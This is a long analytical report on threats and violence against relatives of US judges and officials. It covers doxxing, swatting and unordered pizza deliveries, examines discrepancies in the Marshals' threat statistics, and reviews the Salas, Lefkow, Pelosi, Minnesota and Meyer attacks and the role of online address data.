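# Targeting family members to intimidate public figures

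## What the tactic is and how often it is recorded

People who want to frighten or punish a judge, an official, a journalist or a celebrity sometimes target a member of that person's family instead. They might email death threats to a judge's daughter, post the address of a minister's parents, or send the police to a reporter's house on a false alarm while the children are in bed.

A public figure here is someone widely known through an office, a profession or celebrity. A relative is a spouse, partner, child, parent or sibling, though laws often use the narrower term "immediate family". Most relatives are private individuals who have not sought a public role. Some have, such as a federal judge's brother who had run Denver's public schools before activists attacked him online in 2025.

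Methods include doxxing, swatting and unordered deliveries. Doxxing is publishing someone's home address or other identifying details without consent, usually so that others can reach them. One source of these details is data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Swatting is making a false emergency report to send armed police to someone's home. Unordered deliveries are food or goods sent anonymously to show that the sender knows the address, a practice the press calls "pizza doxxing". Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, told CBS News that he and his children had all received pizzas this way.

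### Three patterns that look alike

Sometimes the aim is to influence a decision the public figure has not yet made. The sender might threaten to hurt a judge's son unless the judge dismisses a case, or a journalist's son unless the journalist drops a story. Such a threat can work only if the public figure hears of it before deciding and understands what the sender wants.

Retaliation comes after the decision and does not have to include a demand. The Reuters investigation *These judges ruled against Trump. Then their families came under attack* (Parker, Spector and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge who ruled against the Trump administration and soon afterwards got an email from someone hoping that a terrorist would kill the judge and the judge's family.

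Other attacks are meant for the public figure but hit whoever is at home. In 2020 a gunman killed Judge Esther Salas's son and wounded her husband at their house in New Jersey. Police later told Salas that she had been the intended target, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Marshals' Blind Spots Leave Judges Vulnerable to Threats*.

Retaliation and advance pressure are hard to tell apart when the public figure still has decisions to make. In March 2025, Judge James Boasberg temporarily blocked a set of deportations, and within days activists began attacking his daughter online. The case was still open, and in April he found probable cause to hold the administration in criminal contempt. People who posted attacks between the two rulings could have been punishing him for the first, warning him about the next, or both.

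An attack at the house is easier to separate from the other two. The distinction matters because a relative's death at a judge's front door is poor evidence that anyone set out to hurt a relative, and because the remedies differ. Hiding the judge's home address may help against a gunman at the door, but it does little for a grown daughter in another city whose employer lists its staff online.

Kidnapping for ransom also uses a relative as leverage, but the kidnapper wants money. Kidnappers therefore choose a wealthy family, hold someone to exchange for payment, and usually keep the crime quiet until they are paid. Someone intimidating a public figure wants a ruling, a vote, silence or simply fear. They don't need a captive, and publicity often helps them. The two crimes overlap when captors demand an official act, such as the release of a prisoner, instead of money.

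### Why relatives are a distinct class of victim

Judge John Coughenour of Seattle had just been through a bomb threat and a swatting, and his wife was at home when the police arrived. "We signed up for this when we took the job, but they didn't," he told Parker and colleagues, and he said he worried more for her than for himself.

Relatives also get much less protection, because governments build protection around the person who holds the office. In the United States, the U.S. Marshals Service guards federal judges. Its director told the Senate in 2005 that the Marshals protect a threatened judge in chambers, at home with the family, and on the way to and from work (Reyna, 2005). A spouse or young child who lives with the judge benefits from this protection, but a relative who lives elsewhere does not.

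The Marshals have sometimes escorted a judge's child to school. Jon Trainum, who led the agency's protection operations for five years, told Parker and colleagues that adult children and other relatives who live on their own are harder to guard because the agency does not have enough people and would probably have to take them from other work.

Federal judges themselves rarely have round-the-clock security and typically get individual protection outside the courthouse only when the danger to them rises, HuffPost reported after the Salas shooting. A federal programme offers them free home security systems, but these don't protect relatives who live elsewhere. In April 2025, 1,972 of the 2,726 eligible judges (about 72%) had enrolled, according to Fix the Court (2026), a group that campaigns for openness in the federal courts.

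Enrolment in the judiciary's programme for reducing personal information online was even more lopsided. By 1 December 2023, the programme had enrolled nearly 1,635 active judges and 72 family members, Bloomberg Law reported. That is about one relative for every 23 judges, although most judges presumably have several relatives.

Ninety-three judges required enhanced security in May 2026 because of the cases they were hearing, up from 67 in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Report Increased Security Needs Due to Rising Threats* (2026). Each added security detail draws on the same staff who would have to protect judges' adult children.

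In November 2025, Congress approved $203.5 million for lawmakers' security, of which about $100 million went to House members and their families, according to CBS News' *Inside the surge of threats against public officials*.

### What the Marshals count

The Marshals publish a yearly count of threats to federal judges. The US government's fiscal year runs from October to September, so fiscal 2025 ended on 30 September 2025. These are the figures in the U.S. Marshals Service's *Protective Investigations*:

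| Fiscal year | Threats to judges | Different judges threatened | Investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 403 | 302 | 1,362 |
| 2023 | 630 | 455 | 1,060 |
| 2024 | 509 | 379 | 822 |
| 2025 | 564 | 396 | 807 |
| 2026 (to 15 June) | 347 | 266 | 477 |

Threats rose by 11% between 2024 and 2025 but stayed below the 2023 peak. The 396 judges threatened in 2025 were about 15% of the roughly 2,700 whom the Marshals protect.

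The 2026 row covers only eight and a half months. Bloomberg Law's *Hundreds of US Judges Received Over 400 Threats Since October* (2025) reported 408 threats against 297 judges at almost the same date a year earlier, so the 2026 count was about 15% lower. If the rest of the year followed the same pattern as 2025, the total would be about 480, but this is a rough extrapolation, and one inflammatory case over the summer could have made it wrong.

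This table counts one "threat" for each judge named as threatened in each investigation. An investigation that names three judges adds three threats. A judge named in three investigations also adds three threats, but only one to the column of different judges. The number of messages does not affect the count. After Judge John McConnell ruled against a federal funding freeze in early 2025, the Rhode Island courthouse received more than 600 calls and emails, some taunting his family. If the Marshals handled them all in one investigation, they appear in the table as one threat.

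The "investigations" column covers more than threats to judges. The U.S. Marshals Service's *2026 Facts and Figures* (2026) gives the same 807 for fiscal 2025 and describes it as threats and potential threats to everyone the agency protects, which includes about 30,300 prosecutors and court officials as well as the judges. Investigations fell by two fifths between 2022 and 2025 while threats to judges rose, so a writer who uses the investigations column to track threats to judges will wrongly report a decline.

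It is less clear how serious a message must be before the Marshals record it. Their published definition covers communications, contacts and behaviour that "pose a potential danger", which leaves a lot to the investigator's judgment. In April 2025, Fix the Court asked for a detailed description of what counts as a threat. Ten months later, the U.S. Marshals Service's *Interim Response to Freedom of Information/Privacy Act Request 2025-USMS-001209* (2026) supplied a link to the public table.

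### Why the published figures differ

The numbers in news reports do not match. Parker and colleagues, citing the Marshals, give 179 threats in 2019, 457 in 2023 and 364 in 2024, but the current table has 630 for 2023 and 509 for 2024. Bloomberg Law obtained a count of "substantiated" threats through a freedom-of-information request. That count has 178 for 2019 and 311 for 2022, while the table has 403 for 2022.

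These older figures look like a single series, since the two versions for 2019 differ by one. They are also close to the table's count of different judges (311 against 302 for 2022, 457 against 455 for 2023, and 364 against 379 for 2024). The Marshals may previously have counted each threatened judge, or each substantiated case, about once, but this is a guess from the numbers, and the agency's definitions do not confirm it.

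*Federal Judges Got Over 500 Threats Since October, Marshals Say* (Monyak, 2025) reports 513 threats against 364 judges in the first eleven months of fiscal 2025. This 364 is a number of people, from a different year, and is unrelated to the other figure of 364.

Other counts measure different things under similar names:

- In fiscal 2019 the Marshals logged 4,449 "threats and inappropriate communications" against all the people they protect, HuffPost reported. That is about 25 times the 179 threats to judges in the older series for 2019.
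- Chief Justice John Roberts counted more than 1,000 "serious threats" over five years, according to Barr (2025), in *Threats to federal judges increasing, US Marshals Service warns*. The current table has over 1,500 threats in fiscal 2022 to 2024 alone.
- "Security incidents of significant concern" rose by 57% in fiscal 2025, as ABC News' *US judges reveal panic buttons, private security in chilling new reports* (2026) relates. Inkstick traces the figure to the judiciary's budget summary for fiscal 2027.

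The 57% rise is the hardest of these figures to reconcile with the others, because threats in the Marshals' table rose by only 11% in the same year. In March 2026 the courts' administrators expected significant incidents to rise again, but by June the threat count was running below the previous year's. Both can be true if fewer judges receive threats but more of the threats are grave. Different rules for what to log would produce the same result, and the published totals don't show which explanation is correct.

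Inconsistent record-keeping makes the counts somewhat less reliable. Bloomberg Law reported in 2023 that the Marshals' tracking system originated in work on prisoners and fugitives, and that staff had entered magistrate judges under at least four different titles. There was no national count for the roughly 30,000 state court judges. Comparisons between years are useful mainly within a single series, and none of these series supports a claim about American judges as a whole.

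### Where relatives appear in the figures

The Marshals' table has no column for relatives, and its definitions do not make clear whether a threat sent only to a judge's sister counts as a threat to the judge. Some of the 564 threats in fiscal 2025 surely mentioned a spouse or a child, but the total does not show how many.

The figures for Congress have a similar gap. The U.S. Capitol Police investigated 14,938 "concerning statements, behaviors and communications" in 2025, up from 9,474 in 2024, according to CBS News. That total combines cases involving lawmakers, their families, their staff and the Capitol buildings, so the cases involving families can't be counted separately.

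Prosecution counts do not show how often families are targeted either. CBS News reviewed court records from all 94 federal districts and found 126 people charged in 2025 with threatening federal or senior state officials, 12 of them in cases that included threats against judges. The reporters sorted the cases by the official concerned, so a Maryland man accused of threatening to murder Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and her family would be counted in such a tally under members of Congress.

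So these official figures cannot show how often relatives receive threats, or whether such threats are growing faster than threats to the officials themselves. Changes in the judges' total, including the lower count in early 2026, may not reflect changes in threats against their families. In an April 2025 letter, ten Democratic senators asked the Marshals what the agency had done for judges' families and whether it had the capacity to analyse trends in threats against them (Office of Senator Padilla, 2025).

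Reporters and academics have counted some cases instead. Parker and colleagues found at least 11 federal judges whose families had faced threats or harassment after rulings against the Trump administration in early 2025. This is a minimum, because it covers one kind of ruling over a few months and includes only what reporters could find or what people would tell them.

Two studies published in 2026 drew on long interviews with judges. Researchers at New York University and the University of California, Berkeley interviewed 34 serving judges, including 32 district and appellate judges split evenly between Democratic and Republican nominees. Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, interviewed 35 sitting and retired judges, eight of them Republican nominees. ABC News reported that many of the judges in the NYU and Berkeley study were worried about their families.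 Anonymous senders had pizzas delivered to the homes of judges and their relatives, according to NYU School of Law's *NYU's Rule of Law Lab and Berkeley Judicial Institute Document Surging Threats* (2026).

Interviews on this scale are good evidence of what being targeted is like, but they can't reliably establish how common it is. Judges who have been targeted have more reason to agree to an interview, and the two groups of interviewees overlap, since Salas took part in both. The NYU and Berkeley researchers want the Marshals and the courts' administrators to collect and publish reliable data on threats, investigations and prosecutions.

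## The 2020 attack on Judge Salas's family and other attacks at home

Roy Den Hollander, who killed Judge Esther Salas's son in July 2020, was a 72-year-old New York lawyer who had worked on a case in her court. In that case, filed in 2015, a mother sued the US government on behalf of her teenage daughter, who wanted to register for the military draft. The law requires men to register and does not let women. Den Hollander, who called himself an anti-feminist and had previously sued nightclubs over "ladies' night" discounts, was one of the daughter's lawyers. He was not a plaintiff in the case, though some later accounts call him a former plaintiff.

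He came to believe that Salas was dragging the case out to protect her career. The case did move slowly. Salas (2019), in *Kyle-LaBell v. Selective Service System*, recounted that she had asked both sides in June 2016 to report on what Congress was doing about the draft, and that the lawsuit did not resume until July 2017. But her 2019 opinion mostly favoured his side and allowed the case to continue. She refused the government's request to wait for a commission that was studying the draft, and she held that a 1981 Supreme Court ruling in favour of male-only registration did not block the daughter's main claim. She dismissed only a second claim that overlapped with it.

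Three months later he handed the case to other lawyers. He had cancer and said he was terminally ill. That year he also posted more than 2,000 pages of writing online, much of it abuse of women, including female judges. In one document he wrote that things would begin to change when men, before killing themselves, started killing the people who had ruined their lives.

### Two killings in eight days

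Den Hollander's first victim was Marc Angelucci, a 52-year-old California lawyer who represented men in sex-discrimination cases and had been working on a separate challenge to the male-only draft. Den Hollander was reportedly furious because he considered the issue his own, according to the ABA Journal's *An attack on a judge's family is putting judicial security center stage*.

According to the San Bernardino County Sheriff's Department's *Homicide detectives have confirmed Roy Den Hollander is the suspect* (2020), Den Hollander arrived in San Bernardino by train on 7 July, rented a car, drove to Angelucci's house on 11 July, shot him, and left California by train. He had posed as a deliveryman. When someone else answered the door, he insisted that Angelucci sign for the package in person, a reporter who covered the murder recalled in CBS News' *Federal judge whose son was killed in ambush*.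 He fired when Angelucci came to the door.

Eight days later, on a Sunday afternoon, he used the same disguise at Salas's house in New Jersey. The family had spent the weekend celebrating Daniel Anderl's 20th birthday, and Daniel and his mother were clearing up in the basement when the doorbell rang. Salas's husband, Mark Anderl, looked out and saw what appeared to be a FedEx driver. A Sunday delivery seemed odd to him, but the pandemic had closed the courts and his wife was getting a lot of packages at home.

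Daniel ran upstairs and opened the door. The man asked him to fetch the judge to sign for an envelope, according to Joe Denahan, who led the FBI's response. Almost immediately, the man began shooting, hitting Daniel in the chest and Mark Anderl three times. The gunman had gone by the time Salas got upstairs. Daniel died that day, and his father survived after several operations.

The next day New York state troopers found Den Hollander dead in the Catskill mountains, about 150 miles away, with a gunshot wound to the head and a pistol beside him. They also found a FedEx envelope addressed to Salas in his car. The trooper who found it had seen the news from New Jersey, and the state police called the FBI. The car also contained Angelucci's address, which led investigators to connect the two murders, 2,800 miles apart. Tests later matched the pistol to both, according to CBS News' *Opposite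 coasts, similar crimes, one gunman*, and the FBI concluded that he had acted alone.

### What he knew about the family

Two weeks after the attack, Salas said in *Statement from U.S. District Judge Esther Salas* that the gunman had known where she lived and which church the family attended, and had compiled "a complete dossier on me and my family". The following February, in an interview for CBS News' *Federal judges call for increased security after threats jump 400%*, she said he also had information about her routes to work and her son's school and baseball games. Asked whether all of it came from legal sources, she answered, "All open sources, they call it."

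CBS News' *U.S. Judge Esther Salas tells her story on 60 Minutes* reports that the attacker got the information legally on the internet. The federal judiciary took the same position in the U.S. Courts' *Congress Passes the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act* (2022), which announced the passage of a federal law on judges' personal data. The law is named after Salas's son, and New Jersey had passed its own version within months of his murder.

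None of these accounts names a website. The attacker could easily have found a home address, a school and a church online, but a judge's route to work is harder to find there. He may have followed her, since CBS News also reported that he had been stalking the family. He had also worked as a private investigator, so he knew more about finding people than most angry litigants do. The public evidence supports the claim that he used online information, but it does not show how much he got that way or whether any of it came from a data broker.

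The dossier covered Daniel's school and baseball games, which could also suggest that Den Hollander meant to hurt him, but the games were also a place where he might find Salas. A list of targets in Den Hollander's car named judges, doctors and people he had fallen out with, including Angelucci and a comedian he had tried to sue for slander. Two people with direct knowledge of the material told the Associated Press (2020) that he also had items relating to Janet DiFiore, then New York's chief judge, and a typed document on about a dozen other women, some of them judges. In a storage locker, FBI agents found a second gun and a folder on Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor that covered her favourite restaurants, her gym and her friends. PBS's *Judge says lawyer who killed her son also tracked Sotomayor* attributes the account of this discovery to Salas, who made it public.

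People have since used the murder to intimidate others. Salas told PBS News in *'Lives are at stake'* (2025) that strangers were sending pizzas to judges and their children in Daniel's name.

### Judge Lefkow's husband and mother, 2005

A similar attack preceded the one on Salas's family. In February 2005, Judge Joan Lefkow came home in Chicago to find her husband and mother shot dead. The killer was Bart Ross, an electrician who blamed doctors for disfiguring him during cancer treatment. Lefkow had dismissed his malpractice lawsuit.

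Ross shot himself in Wisconsin about ten days later when a police officer stopped his van, and he left letters confessing to the murders. By his account, he had broken into the basement to wait for Lefkow and kill her. Her husband found him there, so Ross shot him and then her mother, who had heard the noise. He waited for Lefkow for a while and then left. This account fits the evidence, since Ross had a grievance against Lefkow and none against her 89-year-old mother, though a murderer's explanation deserves some suspicion.

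The public account of the case does not include how Ross found the house. White supremacists had posted the address online during an earlier dispute, and their leader was later convicted of soliciting Lefkow's murder. After the two killings, police first suspected his followers, but Ross had no known connection with them.

Lefkow asked Congress that year to spend part of a $12 million appropriation on security at judges' homes. She told the ABA Journal that she thought "Oh, no. Not again" when she heard about the attack on the Salas family.

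### Paul Pelosi, 2022

In the early hours of 28 October 2022, David DePape broke into the San Francisco home of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, woke her husband, Paul, and asked where she was. She and her security detail were in Washington. Paul Pelosi managed to call the police. When officers came to the door, DePape hit him with a hammer and fractured his skull.

DePape told investigators that he had planned to hold the Speaker hostage and question her, and to break her kneecaps if she lied. He wanted other members of Congress to see her in a wheelchair and learn that their actions had consequences. His plan to intimidate public figures was unusually explicit, but he meant to injure the Speaker herself as the warning, rather than a relative.

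A federal jury convicted him in November 2023 of attempting to kidnap a federal official and of assaulting a member of an official's immediate family. To convict him on the second charge, the jury had to find that he attacked the husband to retaliate against the wife for her work, although he had broken in expecting to find her. He received 30 years, and a state court later added a life sentence.

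The location of the Pelosis' house was already publicly known. Vandals had sprayed graffiti on its garage door and left a pig's head outside on New Year's Day 2021, and news outlets around the world covered it. Even if DePape looked up the address online, removing it from people-search sites would probably not have kept him from finding it.

### The Minnesota legislators, 2025

Vance Boelter set out in the early morning of 14 June 2025 wearing body armour and dressed as a police officer, according to the Department of Justice's *After Two-Day Manhunt, Suspect Charged with Shooting Two Minnesota Lawmakers* (2025). He shot State Senator John Hoffman and Hoffman's wife at their home, and both survived. He then killed Melissa Hortman, the top Democrat in the Minnesota House and its former Speaker, and her husband, Mark, at their home. FOX 9's *Minnesota lawmaker shootings* (2025), citing an FBI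 affidavit, reports that he went to four legislators' homes that night and got the victims to answer the door before he shot them. After a gunfight with police, he fled on foot, leaving his car behind.

Police found guns and notebooks in the car. Those notebooks and others found at his home listed more than 45 state and federal officials, "mostly or all Democrats", according to court papers quoted by KRDO, a Colorado television station. Some entries included home addresses and the names of family members. Hortman appeared in several of the lists, with details about her house and family.

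Boelter pleaded guilty in federal court in June 2026 after prosecutors said they would not seek the death penalty, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Man pleads guilty to assassinating top Minnesota Democrat, husband* (2026). He received two life sentences the following month, Schwartz reported in *Minnesota man gets two life terms for political killings* (2026).

In one notebook, Boelter had listed 11 people-search sites. These are data brokers' public websites, which sell or show a named person's address, phone number and likely relatives. Experts told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that this was the strongest evidence yet recovered tying a data broker to the murder of a public official. One of them, Jeff Jockisch, called the evidence that Boelter had used data brokers "overwhelming", though he has a commercial interest in that conclusion because his company sells digital protection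 to executives.

The affidavit makes a weaker claim than he does. In the passage quoted by The Record, the agent wrote that Boelter's preparations included "identifying several websites" where users can look up home addresses and relatives' names. KRDO reported this as Boelter having used the sites. A list of sites shows that Boelter was interested in them, while a purchase record or search history would show that he got Hortman's address from one. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported soon after the attack that it was unclear whether he had used these sites or other public sources, and Newstalk ZB, a New Zealand broadcaster, also treated the question as open.

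He wrote down 11 websites for finding addresses, as well as addresses themselves, so he probably used at least one of the sites. But politicians' addresses also appear in official and campaign records, and he might have found some there. He pleaded guilty, so no federal trial tested whether he used the sites.

### Judge Meyer and his wife, 2026

On the afternoon of 18 January 2026, someone in a disguise knocked at the home of Judge Steven Meyer and his wife in Lafayette, Indiana, and claimed to have found their dog. The visitor then fired through the front door, hitting Meyer in the arm and his wife in the hip. Both were in hospital in a stable condition. Indiana's chief justice warned judges across the state to be vigilant about their security.

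Within a week police had arrested five people on charges including attempted murder, conspiracy to commit murder, bribery and obstruction of justice. Den Hollander and Ross acted alone over personal grievances, but the Indiana suspects are accused of acting as a group. The bribery and obstruction counts suggest that the authorities suspect an attempt to interfere with a court case, though this is an inference from the names of the charges, and the arrests do not prove any of them.

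If the suspicion is right, the shooting resembles a 2015 attack in Texas. The ABA Journal reported that Chimene Onyeri shot Judge Julie Kocurek in her driveway, in front of her teenage son, because Onyeri believed she was going to send him to prison. He wanted to kill her before she could rule, not pressure her to rule differently.

Local police usually protect state judges like Meyer and Kocurek, if anyone does. The ABA Journal described a 2020 survey of 572 judges in which some said that local police often did not know where judges lived. Whoever attacked Meyer had found the judge's home, but how they found it has not become public.

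### Were the relatives the targets?

People often cite these attacks as proof that extremists now go after officials' families. The description is accurate about who got hurt:

| Attack | Killed | Wounded | Where the official was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lefkow, 2005 | Husband and mother | None | Out |
| Salas, 2020 | Son | Husband | In the basement |
| Pelosi, 2022 | None | Husband | In Washington |
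| Minnesota, 2025 | Melissa Hortman and her husband | John Hoffman and his wife | At home |
| Meyer, 2026 | None | Meyer and his wife | At home |

Relatives were eight of the eleven people killed or wounded, and four of the five who died. These numbers don't show how dangerous it is to be an official's relative, since the cases became well known as attacks on families partly because relatives were hurt. Attacks at home have also killed judges themselves. The ABA Journal lists four federal judges murdered in the four decades before 2020, and three died this way: one outside his house, one in his front yard and one when he opened a mail bomb.

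The last column of the table is better evidence about intent. In the three attacks that left the official unhurt, the attacker could not reach her. In Minnesota and Indiana, the gunmen could reach the officials and shot them. This pattern fits attackers who came for the official and shot whoever else was there. Someone who set out to hurt a relative could have gone to the relative's workplace or college, or waited until the official was away. There is no sign of this in any of the five cases.

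There is especially good evidence that Salas was the target. Den Hollander asked for her by name and carried an envelope addressed to her, and in California a week earlier he had waited until the person he wanted came to the door before he fired. It is unclear why he did not wait in New Jersey too. Denahan suggests that Daniel and his father got in the way, telling NBCUniversal News Group (2021) that they "put up a strong enough defense of their home" to stop the gunman coming further in. Den Hollander may also have been willing to kill anyone in the house, even if he had come for the judge.

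The Minnesota shootings are the hardest case to fit this reading. The Justice Department described a plan to inflict fear and violence on elected officials "and their families", and Boelter had written down relatives' names. He shot a spouse at both houses where he opened fire, so it seems fair to count the spouses among his intended victims. But he organised his lists around officials, and there is no evidence that he chose the Hortmans' house because of Mark Hortman. He targeted relatives in addition to the officials, rather than in their place.

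All five attacks fit mainly the third pattern described earlier, in which an attack meant for a public figure hits whoever is at home. The motives varied. Ross was retaliating for a ruling, and Den Hollander for delays he imagined Salas had caused. DePape wanted to frighten the rest of Congress. None of the attackers sent an official a demand backed by a threat to a relative, so none of the attacks counts as advance pressure.

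Frederick Calhoun, a threat-management consultant who studied 3,000 case reports from the Marshals' files, offers one reason why the violent cases look so different from the threatening ones. He divides people who menace judges into "howlers", who make a lot of noise but rarely act, and "hunters", who prepare an attack and are less likely to announce it with a direct threat. The ABA Journal considered Den Hollander a hunter. If Calhoun is right, counts of threats mostly measure howlers, so a fall in those counts would be weak evidence that the risk of another shooting at a judge's home had fallen. But his study covered 1789 to 1993, and people who now post their grievances online for years may give more warning than their predecessors did. Den Hollander's writings, for example, were public long before the July 2020 attack.

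### How far online address data explains the attacks

All five attackers needed to know where an official lived. But blaming online data for an attack requires evidence that the attacker found the address online and some reason to think he couldn't easily have found it another way.

The judiciary and Judge Salas both attribute Den Hollander's information to public sources, and the judiciary specifically mentions the internet. It is doubtful that he needed those sources to find her home, because he was a trained investigator with months to prepare and was apparently willing to follow her. In the Minnesota case, there is strong circumstantial evidence that Boelter consulted people-search sites, but no published proof that either address came from one. The location of the Pelosi home was already well known. In the Lefkow and Meyer cases, the role of online data is an assumption.

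The record is thin partly because few of these cases went to a full trial. Den Hollander and Ross killed themselves, and Boelter pleaded guilty. Investigators may know much more than they have published, since the FBI had Den Hollander's files and could have asked the people-search companies for Boelter's account records. If they did, the results would be more useful to lawmakers than another hearing about whether addresses are easy to find.

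Still, making a judge's address harder to find could help, even if it would not have saved Daniel Anderl. An attacker who has to follow a judge home needs more time and is more likely to be noticed than one who can look up the address by name. Two weeks after the murder, Salas asked lawmakers to act. She accepted that another attack might happen anyway, but argued that judges could at least be harder to find.

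## Threats, unordered deliveries, false police calls and public accusations

Most people who try to frighten an official through a relative never go near the family's home. They send a threatening message, have a pizza delivered to the home, call the police with a false story or post an accusation online, all of which take little effort. These methods are frightening mainly because the family can't tell whether the sender will go further, and judges' families have known since the murder of Judge Salas's son that someone might kill a relative.

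### Direct threats

A woman related to a judge in a high-profile Trump case began receiving private messages after people claimed online that she had influenced the judge's rulings. Parker and colleagues reported that one sender threatened to drive to her home, beat her, and then put a bounty on the judge. Another hinted that she would soon be dead and included a photo of someone with an assault rifle.

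She dismissed the first posts about her. As the messages multiplied, she socialised less, avoided meeting new people and watched for strange cars on her block. She also searched the internet for pictures of herself that strangers might misrepresent.

A threat like this takes minutes to write, but it gives prosecutors evidence in the sender's own words. In 2024 federal agents arrested Panos Anastasiou, a 76-year-old Alaskan, for allegedly threatening to injure and kill six Supreme Court justices and some of their relatives. According to the Justice Department's *Alaska Man Arrested for Threatening U.S. Supreme Court Justices, Their Family Members*, he sent more than 465 messages through the court's public website over about 16 months and wanted to retaliate for decisions he disliked.

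If the charges are accurate, he behaved like one of Calhoun's "howlers", who rarely act, but someone reading the first few messages can't know that. A Florida state judge told WLRN (2025) that she had reported a death threat to the FBI, the sheriff and the state police, and was told that the ones who bark don't usually bite. This is probably right on average, but it didn't help her tell whether her sender was an exception.

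Some threats also contain a demand. In 2020 Al Schmidt was the only Republican on the three-member board that ran Philadelphia's elections, and he publicly defended the count. He later told the House committee investigating the January 6 attack that the threats he received were fairly general until President Trump criticised him by name on Twitter. After that they became more graphic and included his relatives' names and ages, his address and pictures of his home. In testimony to the Senate Rules Committee in October 2021, he quoted one message: "Tell the truth or your three kids will be fatally shot." The sender apparently wanted him to endorse the fraud claims he had rejected. The personal details showed that someone had researched the family, which gave them more reason to take these threats seriously than vague ones.

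Governments spend far more responding to threats than senders spend making them. The Marshals used to run one or two full-time protective details a year and now run between five and nine, according to *Statement of Gadyaces S. Serralta* (2026), the agency director's testimony to a Senate committee. The administration's 2027 budget request includes $34.7 million and 78 new positions for this work.

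### Unordered deliveries

An unordered delivery can be threatening without any words because it shows that a stranger has the address. Law enforcement officials told ABC News, in a report carried by 6abc, that many public officials have received unordered pizzas in recent years. Hawkins writes in *Fake pizza orders sent to judges seen as threat to judicial safety* that a wave of deliveries to judges began in February 2025 and soon covered at least seven states.

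That spring the orders became more menacing when senders began placing them in the name of Salas's murdered son, Daniel Anderl, whose killer had posed as a deliveryman. A judge who recognised the name would understand the pizza as a death threat, while the driver and the restaurant would notice nothing odd. Judge John McConnell of Rhode Island has had six death threats he considers credible, but he said the "most heartbreaking call" came when the Marshals told him about a pizza in Daniel's name, according to CBS News' *Federal judges warn of rise in threats and harassment*.

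AP's *Judges who rule against Trump are getting ‘pizza doxings’* (2025) reports that pizzas in Daniel's name arrived at Judge Robert Lasnik's home and at the homes of his two adult children, who live in different cities. Lasnik took this to mean that his children could end up dead like Daniel. Whoever placed the orders must have found out who his children were and where each lived, which takes more effort than finding one judge's house.

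The Lasniks received the deliveries after a television station in the judge's region picked up an article in which he criticised attacks on judges, not after a ruling. Similarly, Judge Richard Boulware of Las Vegas told a conference that judges were in a "dark space" because of rising threats, and his family received a pizza the same night, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges Mull ‘Extraordinary Times’ Over Threats, Trump Era*. If senders respond to public comments as well as rulings, judges have a reason to keep quiet about the threats, and their silence would make the problem look smaller than it is.

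Some security analysts think a delivery might also be a way to check an address or draw an official to the front door before an attack, according to CBS News' *Federal judges targeted nationwide by "pizza doxxings"*. This is possible, but Lasnik and McConnell described no attack after their deliveries. The use of Daniel's name also fits poorly with this explanation, because someone who only wanted to confirm where a judge lived would have no reason to alarm the household and bring in the Marshals.

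#### How many deliveries there have been

The estimates differ partly because people count different things. By early May 2025, Parker and colleagues had identified at least a dozen judges who had received pizzas after ruling against the administration, and at least ten who had received them in Daniel's name. Hawkins reported the same month that judges thought there might have been hundreds of deliveries. At the end of July, Lasnik said he knew of more than 50 judges, not counting their relatives. Salas said the Marshals had told her of more than 100 cases since 2024 involving federal judges and their families, most of them in 2025.

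More than 100 is probably the best figure for that date because it came from the agency investigating the deliveries, though it reached the public secondhand. By the following spring, Law.com was reporting hundreds of pizzas, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judges warn of rising threats to safety of judiciary*.

Some judges receive several pizzas, so a count of pizzas will be higher than a count of judges. Judge Michelle Childs, who leads the Federal Judges Association, had received seven by the time Scottish Legal News covered the deliveries. Colorado's chief justice, Monica Márquez, had received so many that she had stopped counting, Salas told CBS News. Márquez is a state judge, so the Marshals' figures would not include her. Very few states track threats against their own judges, an analyst at the National Center for State Courts told Straight Arrow News for *From pizza intimidation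 to murder attempts, American judges are under attack*. In November 2025 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to create a national record, but it stalled in the House.

#### Who sent them

Salas has called the deliveries a "targeted, concentrated, coordinated attack on judges". At about the same time, she told CBS News that nobody knew whether a group or just a few people were responsible. The public evidence is closer to her second statement. The repeated use of one name in several states suggests a single source, but news organisations had reported the name by May 2025, so anyone could have copied it after that.

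Investigators may also suspect someone abroad. The Marshals' director, Gadyaces Serralta, told The Washington Times (2026) in March that the FBI and the CIA had helped with the investigation, which was still open. The CIA collects foreign intelligence and has no police powers inside the United States, so its involvement would be strange if every lead were domestic. But Serralta did not say that the senders were foreign. The CIA might have helped to rule out a foreign source, or to trace orders that only appeared to come from overseas.

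Serralta said he was "very satisfied" with the investigation's progress, but it appears that by December 2026 no arrest for the deliveries to federal judges had become public, nor had any official finding about who was behind them.

In March 2025, Jonathan Mark Miller placed two online food orders, totaling about $635, for delivery to the homes of two Florida state judges in the Tampa area. Both orders were cancelled before any food arrived. One of the judges had a hearing on a temporary injunction scheduled for the day of the first order. Investigators used subpoenas to trace the orders to the internet connection at Miller's home, and he admitted placing them. In May 2026, a court sentenced him to nearly two years in prison, according to Hoodline's *Pizza Prank From Hell Nets Plant City Man Nearly 2 Years* (2026), which draws on the Tampa Bay Times and the Florida Bar.

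Prosecutors charged Miller with fraudulently using the judges' personal information, so they did not have to prove that the pizza deliveries were threats. The case shows that sending an unordered delivery can lead to criminal charges if the police identify the sender. It provides little evidence about the federal deliveries. CBS News reported that some of the Florida orders were in Daniel Anderl's name, but court documents described by IBTimes UK show that the second order used the judge's own name. No public evidence connects Miller to orders outside Florida.

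### False police calls and bomb threats

In January 2025 Judge John Coughenour of Seattle blocked President Trump's order ending birthright citizenship for some children born in the United States. Someone then told the local police that Coughenour had killed his wife. Officers came to the house with their guns drawn and found her alive. Soon afterwards the FBI received a false report of a bomb at the house (Goldstein-Street, 2025, *‘It’s just so disgusting’*).

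Swatting lets a caller put a family in physical danger from a distance. Officers who believe a man has just murdered his wife will expect violence when they arrive, and the people inside don't know why armed police are at the door. In 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed an unarmed man after a hoax caller who had never met him reported a shooting and hostages at his address.

The caller also brought Coughenour's wife into a dispute that had nothing to do with her by making her the supposed victim. The judge said she was very upset. After one false call, a family has to wonder about every later police visit, and the police can't ignore the next call from that address in case it is real.

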